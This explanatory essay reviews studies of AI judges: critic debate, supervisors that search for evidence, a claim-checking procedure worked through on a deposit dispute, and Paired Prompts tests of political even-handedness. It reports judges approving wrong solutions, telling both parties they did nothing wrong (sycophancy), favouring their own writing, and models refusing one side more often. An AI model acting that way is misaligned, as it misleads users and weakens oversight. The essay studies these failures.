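Debate clearly helped the first three pairings and had no measurable effect on the other two. With a simpler judge prompt, the first pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points. The gains came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. For the Gemini pairing, wrong approvals fell from 18.3% of all verdicts to 8.3%, and the judge didn't reject more correct solutions.

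### When a critic helps

What Elasky and colleagues call a "usable advantage" requires a critic that recognizes wrong solutions better than the judge does alone, and a judge that tests what the critic tells it. Both conditions held in the three pairings that benefited, and neither held in the other two. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better.

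One programming problem shows how a critic can help. The task was to build a tree (a branching network of points) with a given total size, and the proposer's program accepted totals that no tree can have. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and approved the program. With a critic, the judge had the smallest possible total for n points, which is 2n − 1. It tried three points with a requested total of 3, a case neither of the other models had tested, and found that the program built a tree with a total of 5 instead.

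In one case, the gpt-oss judge also received a useful criticism but didn't act on it. The critic pointed out that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrote a table of checks that included zero, but it relied on a special rule that wasn't in the program and approved the program with a confidence of 0.99. Asking a judge to show its checks could produce a table like this one, so someone still needs to look at the checks themselves.

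A stronger judge benefits less from a critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, which was also the critic, debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The score with debate stayed about the same (0.833 and 0.837), while the score without a critic rose from 0.692 to 0.805.

Elasky and colleagues also tried a form of double consultancy, in which two consultants each solved the problem and defended their own answer. Compared with a single consultant, this raised macro-F1 by 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pairing, which could be due to chance, and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller one. This setup is the closest in the study to a framed pair, although the consultants had no user to please and could both give the same answer.

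### How strong the evidence on verification is

The verification rates come from Claude Opus, which read transcripts and filled in a questionnaire for each one. It recorded, for example, whether the judge worked out its own result, relied on what the other models wrote, or constructed an explanation for a wrong verdict. For the programming problems, it reviewed about 20 transcripts from each of four groups: correct and incorrect solutions that the judge approved or rejected.

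No person checked these labels. The researchers also added categories during the review without going back to earlier transcripts. The drop from 67–82% to 16–31% for gpt-oss is too large to be sampling error, since the margins of error are about 10 to 13 points. But the labels describe what a judge wrote, which may differ from how it reached its verdict.

A single critique worked as well as a full exchange. In the three pairings that benefited, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of problems. The critic's opening usually contained the counterexample or inconsistency the judge needed, and the rebuttals rarely added anything new to test. For the deposit dispute, this suggests asking once for the most serious checkable error in each analysis and skipping the rebuttals.

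Five pairings are too few to establish a general law. A measure unrelated to debate would have a one-in-ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two, and the researchers considered more than one measure. The two parts of the usable advantage held or failed together, so the study can't show which matters more. Both might just reflect how capable the models were. Elasky and colleagues treat the condition as a hypothesis.

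Telling a judge to verify claims doesn't reliably help either. The original judge prompt required a worked example and warned against trusting the proposer's defense. Removing these and related instructions raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's consultancy score from 0.692 to 0.774. The same change lowered the gpt-oss judge's debate score from 0.787 to 0.732, partly because more verdicts were in an unusable format.

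In one case, a Qwen judge with the original prompt rejected a correct solution that the critic had approved. It described a bug that the preceding line of the program prevents. The judge couldn't run the program, so nothing contradicted its mistake. A judge needs evidence that can prove it wrong, such as the program's output or the exact text of the lease.

### A supervisor that looks things up

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which a judge checks claims. Ten copies of an agent separately search the news and estimate the probability of an event. The judge, a supervisor model, then reads their forecasts and reasoning. No user wants a particular result, so the forecasts differ because of chance and what each agent found, not because of framing.

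The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives the landlord a 70% chance of winning in court. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if he wins and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if he loses. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

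They compared three kinds of supervisor with a simple mean of the ten forecasts, on 498 questions:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor selects one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor combines the forecasts from their text alone | 0.1168 |
| Simple mean, with no supervisor | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor searches for facts that could settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

Selecting one of several forecasts was about as accurate as starting with only one, which scored 0.1182 in one comparison and 0.1199 in another. Combining the forecasts based on their text was a little more accurate, but less accurate than taking their mean. Alur and colleagues found that supervisors without search gave too much weight to unusual forecasts.

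The searching supervisor identifies where the forecasts disagree, then writes search queries to settle those points, such as how often similar events have happened or whether an agent's claim is true. It then gives a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is an improvement. The system uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the mean.

This last rule makes the comparison less clear, because the other two supervisors always replaced the mean, even when they were unsure. Some of the searching supervisor's advantage over them may come from keeping the mean when it was unsure. Its advantage over the mean itself was only 0.0015, or about 1.3%. The results are good evidence that a model can do worse than an average by reading and merging texts, but weaker evidence that searching improves much on an average.

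*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, shows that making forecasts agree with each other can make them less accurate. It examines forecasts that can contradict each other, such as the chances that a candidate wins by at least 1% and by at least 5%. An untrained model that reconciled these forecasts removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4.0% worse.

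A small model that the researchers trained on past questions with known outcomes improved the score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% when it didn't see the forecasters' reasoning. So the reasoning contained useful information, and the model could use it without searching. But the model learned to do this from past outcomes, and an ordinary chatbot has had no comparable training on the outcomes of deposit disputes.

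### Checking individual claims

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge that checks one claim at a time. Each test paired two long factual answers, one of which contained planted errors. A tool split each answer into separate claims, searched the web for evidence and passed the results to the judge.

With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the better answer 63% of the time, compared with 81% when it also had the tools. With a longer prompt that told it to write its own answer first, it scored 78% without tools and 80% with them. Much of the improvement therefore didn't require a search. The longer prompt also had other instructions, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from answering first.

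In *CatalogAgent*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a supervisor model settle disagreements between two small models about products on Amazon, such as what a shoe is made of. The supervisor could look up definitions, examine images and supply its own answer. Human reviewers judged its answer correct in 97.3% of a sample of 148 disagreements. But the supervisor was much stronger than the two small models, and without knowing its accuracy when answering alone, we can't tell whether reading the disagreement helped.

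A judge that checks only the points where two analyses conflict would miss errors that both share. In the same study, both small models recorded the closure of a pair of leggings as a zipper instead of "pull-on", because the leggings had a small zipped pocket. Since the models agreed, their answers gave the supervisor no reason to step in, and the error came to light because a seller objected.

### A procedure for a framed pair

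These findings suggest a procedure for the landlord and the tenant, although none of the studies tested all of it on framed pairs:

1. Give the judge the documents and each person's factual claims, but not the two analyses. Ask how much the landlord can deduct, and save the answer.
2. Add the analyses. Ask for a list of the claims on which they conflict, and of the claims that both rely on.
3. Have the judge write down what evidence would settle each claim before it looks for any.
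4. Have it check each claim and quote a passage or show a calculation. Let it mark a claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to settle.
5. Ask for an amount based on the results. Tell the judge that it may reject both analyses and its own first answer.
6. Keep the first answer unless a particular check explains the change.

The answer from the first step is the neutral answer, so comparing it with the final answer shows whether reading the analyses changed anything. Answering first could also make the judge less likely to revise its answer. Ansari and colleagues found that every judge in their panel favored its own answers, so the judge should check its first answer as strictly as it checks the two analyses. The documents are worth collecting because they mattered more than the choice of judge in tests by Kumar and colleagues.

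Deciding what to look for before searching can make the search more efficient. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), an agent that first worked out what an outcome depended on made about 12 searches per question, compared with about 24 for an agent that searched first. Their Brier scores were 0.0802 and 0.0882 respectively (lower is better), but the test covered only 37 events, so the difference in accuracy is uncertain.

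Some checks need a calculation instead of a search. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a judge that can write and run Python code before giving its verdict. In the deposit case, the judge could use code to calculate the paint's remaining value after three years. The landlord and the tenant should also search the lease for any words the judge quotes, which takes a few seconds and would expose an invented clause.

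### The procedure applied to the deposit

Suppose the judge receives the lease, the move-in inventory, photos of the flat, the bills, the landlord's letter and the state's deposit law. Before reading the analyses, it assumes the scuffs are damage and answers $900, with $300 for the door and $600 for the paint.

A judge that only reconciled the two texts could easily take their midpoint, also $900, as confirmation. This judge instead lists the claims and checks them, with these invented results:

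| Claim | Landlord's analysis | Tenant's analysis | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lease requires the tenant to repaint | Yes | No | Lease | Contradicted: no such clause |
| The scuffs count as damage | Yes | No | Photos and official guidance on the law | Contradicted: furniture marks are ordinary wear |
| The door was intact when she moved in | Yes | Not mentioned | Inventory | Supported |
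| Repairing the door cost $300 | Yes | Not mentioned | Bill | Supported |
| The landlord listed his deductions in time | Assumed | Assumed | Date of his letter and the law | Supported |

The landlord can deduct $300 for the door and nothing for the paint. Both analyses and the judge's first answer were wrong. The change from $900 to $300 depends on one passage in the guidance, which the landlord can read for himself.

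The tenant's analysis contributed to this result because its claim that scuffs are ordinary wear led the judge to look for the guidance. If the judge had found the guidance before giving its first answer, it would have reached $300 without needing either analysis.

The last row matters even though the analyses don't disagree about it. If the letter had been late, the law might have barred every deduction, and a judge that checked only the points in conflict would still have awarded the landlord $300.

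### Where checking stops

Searching can't resolve every claim. Suppose the tenant replies that a faulty hinge broke the door, and no photo, repair request or witness can confirm it. The judge should report that the landlord can deduct $300 if the tenant is responsible and nothing if she isn't, rather than settle on $150. It can still look up which side has to prove the cause in court, because that rule may decide the case even if nobody can establish what happened.

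The judge's sources can also be wrong. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that web searches can return fabricated or outdated pages. For the deposit, the official text of the law is safer than a landlord's blog, and the judge should check that the text applies to the right state and date. Even reliable sources don't help with claims that the judge failed to list.

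Checking works best when the question has a definite answer. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), which describes a system for answering biomedical questions, reports that the system's judge was especially effective on yes/no questions, short factual answers and lists. A question about the amount on a repair bill has a definite answer, but a question about whether the landlord acted "reasonably" often doesn't, because courts can agree on the facts and still apply the word differently.

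A conflict over values remains even when every fact is clear. The tenant may think the landlord should forgive the $300 because she paid her rent on time for three years, while he may think anyone who breaks a door should pay for it. The judge can confirm her payment record and his legal right to the money, but it can't determine from any document how generous he ought to be.

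## Grading whether opposite requests were treated equally

When a dispute depends on values, a judge can still check whether the chatbot helped each side equally well. Suppose the landlord asks for a letter arguing that anyone who breaks a door should pay for it, and the tenant asks for one arguing that the landlord should forgive the $300. The judge can compare the two letters without deciding who is right. If the landlord's letter has three paragraphs of reasons and the tenant's has a few vague lines, the chatbot treated them unequally.

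### The Paired Prompts method

AI companies use this kind of grading to test their models for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), from the company that makes Claude, describes a method called Paired Prompts. A tester asks a model for the same kind of help twice, from opposite political positions, such as support for Democratic and then for Republican healthcare policies. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics, and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, evaluations of evidence and funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades the answers on three criteria:

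- Even-handedness is whether both answers engage with the request in similar depth and with equally strong evidence.
- Opposing perspectives is whether an answer acknowledges counterarguments or adds caveats.
- Refusals is whether the model declines to help.

To assess even-handedness, the grader reads both answers and decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the test's public documentation, a pair passes if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability of at least about one half. A pair that barely passes therefore counts as much as an obviously balanced one.

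In the 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 Maverick on 66%. However, the Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their makers' system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude's system prompt includes instructions to be even-handed.

Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, scored higher than any of these. Anthropic's 2026 report on it used the same 1,350 pairs, and a Claude model again graded the answers. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 was graded even-handed on 98.3% of pairs, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Their refusal rates were 2.1% and 5.1%. The improvement in even-handedness came from requests for funny stories with a political message and requests to persuade the user. Anthropic occasionally updates the evaluation, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with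 those from 2025.

### Equal treatment and truth

A chatbot can treat two people equally and still mislead them both. The table is based on the earlier assumption that the landlord can deduct $300 for the door and nothing for the paint.

| What the chatbot does | Equal treatment? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells both that the landlord can deduct $300 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells each, in equal detail, that the whole deposit is theirs | Yes | No |
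| Tells both that the tenant must pay for every scuff | Yes | No |
| Gives the landlord the right answer and refuses to help the tenant | No | Yes, but only he gets an answer |

The second row is the original framed pair from the landlord and the tenant. Paired Prompts could pass it, although *ELEPHANT* counts telling both parties to a conflict that they did nothing wrong as sycophancy. Answering the two sides differently makes sense when the user asks for a persuasive essay, because the user wants only one side. It makes less sense when the landlord asks whether he can keep the deposit, because he needs the answer even if he won't like it.

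Anthropic's grading criteria for explanations, analysis and advice include accuracy. For arguments and opinions, the criteria are evidence and persuasiveness, so an invented statistic could improve an answer's grade if the grader doesn't detect that it's false. Checking accuracy also depends on the grader's knowledge, as it does for any judge without a source.

Accurate answers can also be unequal. If the landlord asks for evidence that furniture marks count as damage, and the law treats them as ordinary wear, an honest chatbot will have less evidence to give him than to give the tenant. A grader that compares the strength of the evidence could mark the pair as biased. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* makes a similar point about users who move toward a candidate after talking to a chatbot. The shift alone doesn't show bias, because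 either a good argument or the omission of key information could have caused it. *AI's Political Architecture* likewise separates questions on which a model should be neutral from those on which truth-seeking requires it to take a stance.

### What agreement between graders shows

To check the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had other models grade some of the same answers. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders in a similar evaluation agreed less often, at 85%.

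Agreement between graders is weaker evidence of reliability when most pairs pass. Two graders that each approved a random 90% of pairs would still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.76 between the two Claude models and 0.55 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. In the documentation, Anthropic acknowledges the imbalance and recommends the human figure as a better benchmark. But if the human evaluation contained fewer balanced pairs, its 85% agreement would have been harder to reach. The 85% is also how often people agreed with each other, so it doesn't show how often they would have agreed with Claude.

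Anthropic also compared the overall scores that different graders gave the six models. For even-handedness, the correlation was above 0.99 between the two Claude graders and 0.86 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. With six models, one very low score can produce most of a correlation. If a second grader reversed the order of the top four models in the 2025 results and left the scores for GPT-5 and Llama 4 unchanged, its scores would still have a correlation of 0.99 with the originals. The correlations therefore support the finding that Llama 4 was less even-handed, but they provide little evidence on whether Gemini's 97% is better than Claude's 94%.

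In an appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic manually reviewed differences between Claude's and GPT-5's grades on a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite and neutral but never did what the user asked. In the deposit case, the equivalent would be writing the landlord a full letter but telling the tenant only that deposits are a complex issue on which people disagree. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both answers helped but one was clearly more persuasive or had better evidence. Claude failed these pairs. The two graders' scores differed most for Llama 4.

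The two graders agreed on most pairs, but they applied the same instructions differently. Where they agreed, the instructions may have been clear, or both graders may have missed the same problem, which is plausible because models make many of the same errors. Agreement rates can't distinguish between these explanations. It could help to plant a difference, such as by removing the evidence from one answer in a balanced pair, and check whether the graders notice it.

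### When the two judges that agree most are wrong

An audit of three judges shows that agreement between judges can be misleading. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write passages for and against positions on 14 topics, in 16 languages. They then had three candidate judges grade 2,419 pairs of passages, using instructions adapted from Anthropic's. The table shows how well the judges agreed on even-handedness and how closely their refusal ratings matched.

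| Judges | Kappa, even-handedness | Correlation, refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Command A and GPT-5.4 mini | 0.61 | −0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Command A and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.20 | −0.35 |

Gemini passed 85.9% of the pairs and GPT-5.4 mini passed 97.2%. Together with their kappa, these rates imply that the two models gave the same verdict on about 88% of pairs, more than the 85% agreement among Anthropic's human graders. Yet Gemini rated five times as many pairs unequal (14.1% against 2.8%).

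Most of the disagreement came from 258 pairs in which Gemini found that the model helped the "for" side more and GPT-5.4 mini found no difference. The researchers checked 12 of these by hand and agreed with Gemini on 11. In some, the model listed the requested arguments against a position and then rebutted each one. In others, it answered a different question or wrote a balanced overview instead of taking the side the user asked for. GPT-5.4 mini found no difference because both answers contained plenty of text, much as GPT-5 had done in Anthropic's sample.

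If Gemini was usually right, the two judges with the highest agreement in the table tended to miss the same unequal pairs, and a majority vote of the three would often have overruled Gemini. But twelve cases are a small sample, and the researchers themselves judged them against the instructions, without independent human grades.

Command A's refusal ratings also ran opposite to those of both other judges, and the researchers concluded that it had read the scale backwards. A single overall agreement rate could easily have hidden this reversal.

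### Grading models from the same company

One objection to Paired Prompts is that a Claude model grades other Claude models, and even itself. Judges can prefer their own writing, so the grader might be more generous to answers in a familiar style. Amayuelas and colleagues compared each of three judges' ratings of its own passages with the average rating from the other two, and found a large effect in one judge. Command A passed 12.9 percentage points more of its own pairs than the other two did on average. Part of that gap may reflect general leniency, since Gemini, one of the other two judges, was strict with most models. GPT-5.4 mini passed 0.23 points more of its own pairs, and Gemini passed 0.45 points fewer, or one pair out of 222.

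*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trained models on answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade the results on Anthropic's 1,350 pairs. It warns that some of the apparent improvement may come from the grader favoring a related model's style, and treats the results only as a sign of the direction of change.

In response to the worry about self-preference, Anthropic says that graders from another company produced broadly similar results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave Gemini and Grok slightly higher scores than it gave either Claude model, which is hard to explain by simple favoritism. This response is reasonable, although it rests mainly on one outside grader and a small subsample.

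Using another grader doesn't remove Anthropic's influence on the test, because Anthropic defines even-handedness, trains Claude toward traits that fit that definition, and wrote the instructions that every grader follows. GPT-5 may apply those instructions fairly and still reward Claude for matching Anthropic's idea of balance. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition, and it has published the prompts and grading instructions so that others can run or change the test.

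Amayuelas and colleagues did something close to that. With Gemini as judge and their own prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on 81.2% of pairs, slightly below the overall rate of 85.5% for the 11 models. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, 99.6%, and the other judges also found almost no problems with its answers. Haiku's result doesn't contradict Anthropic's scores for larger models, because Haiku is small and most of the prompts weren't in English. But it is a reason not to treat a pass rate as a fixed property of a model.

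### Findings that survive a change of judge

The choice of judge affects some results much more than others. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, the three judges agreed on which topics had the most unequal pairs and which side the models favored. With Gemini as the judge, pass rates were between 60% and 75% for gender, immigration and climate change, and above 82% for every other topic. When a pair was unequal, the "for" side got the better answer 11.5 times as often as the "against" side.

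A count made without any judge supports this direction. The researchers searched the passages for phrases that signal a refusal and checked each match by hand. Models refused to argue "against" 2.86 times as often as "for", although three of the 11 models accounted for most of the difference. This is better support than the agreement among the judges, because a bias they shared couldn't have produced the difference in refusals.

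Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, found a similar split between direction and rate. They asked ten models pairs of political questions that either differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", or were built on opposing assumptions. Three judges scored each written answer on its own, using a five-point scale from one side of the issue to the other. The researchers then calculated how far the answers had moved between versions, so no judge had to compare the two texts.

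With either kind of framing, every model's answers moved on average toward the side that the question suggested. This held for all 60 combinations of model, type of framing and judge. But the judges differed greatly on how often the change of terms made a model switch sides:

| Scoring | Seven open-weight models | Three closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the three judges | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B alone | 8.4% | 1.2% |
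| Command A alone | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout alone | 20.5% | 11.3% |

The reversal rate is more sensitive than the average effect because it depends on which side of the midpoint, 3, a judge places each answer. Suppose one judge scores two answers 5 and 3, and another scores them 4 and 2. The difference is two points in both cases, but only the second pair counts as a reversal, because its scores fall on opposite sides of 3. A judge that scores everything a little lower can therefore change the reversal rate without changing the average effect.

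Even the average effects were less certain for some models. Changing the terms shifted Claude Haiku 5.5's answers by 0.13 points in Gemma's ratings and 0.33 in Command A's. Any two judges placed a closed model's answer in the same category (for, against or neutral) only 40% to 58% of the time, compared with 70% to 78% for open-weight models. The research team's own ratings of 200 answers had a correlation of 0.85 with the judges' median, but all 200 came from open-weight models, so this check doesn't cover the closed models, where the judges disagreed most.

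### Asking people on both sides

People who disagree about an issue can also grade the answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that gets as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping the two levels equal. In the study, 7,434 people in the US rated answers on 20 issues that depend on values. Answers with one short paragraph for each side did best most often, and approval from the two sides differed by less than five percentage points on average. The default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama got more approval from liberals than from conservatives, but Grok's didn't.

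In another study, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people rated answers from Google's models as close to politically neutral and those from xAI, which makes Grok, as having the second-strongest left-leaning slant. The two studies disagree about both companies, perhaps because they used different questions or versions of the models. Neither result contradicts the high scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 on Paired Prompts, because a model can help both sides equally well when they ask for arguments and still lean one way when someone asks for its own answer.

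Stray and colleagues' method would work poorly for the deposit. An answer that both the landlord and the tenant approve of might make a good settlement, but their approval wouldn't show what the law allows him to deduct. The two could still use a symmetry check before asking a judge to decide. If a grader finds the tenant's analysis much less thorough than the landlord's, the tenant can ask the chatbot for a fuller one. Suttle and Lillis found that judges often side with the better advocate, so the weaker analysis would put her at a disadvantage unrelated to the flat.
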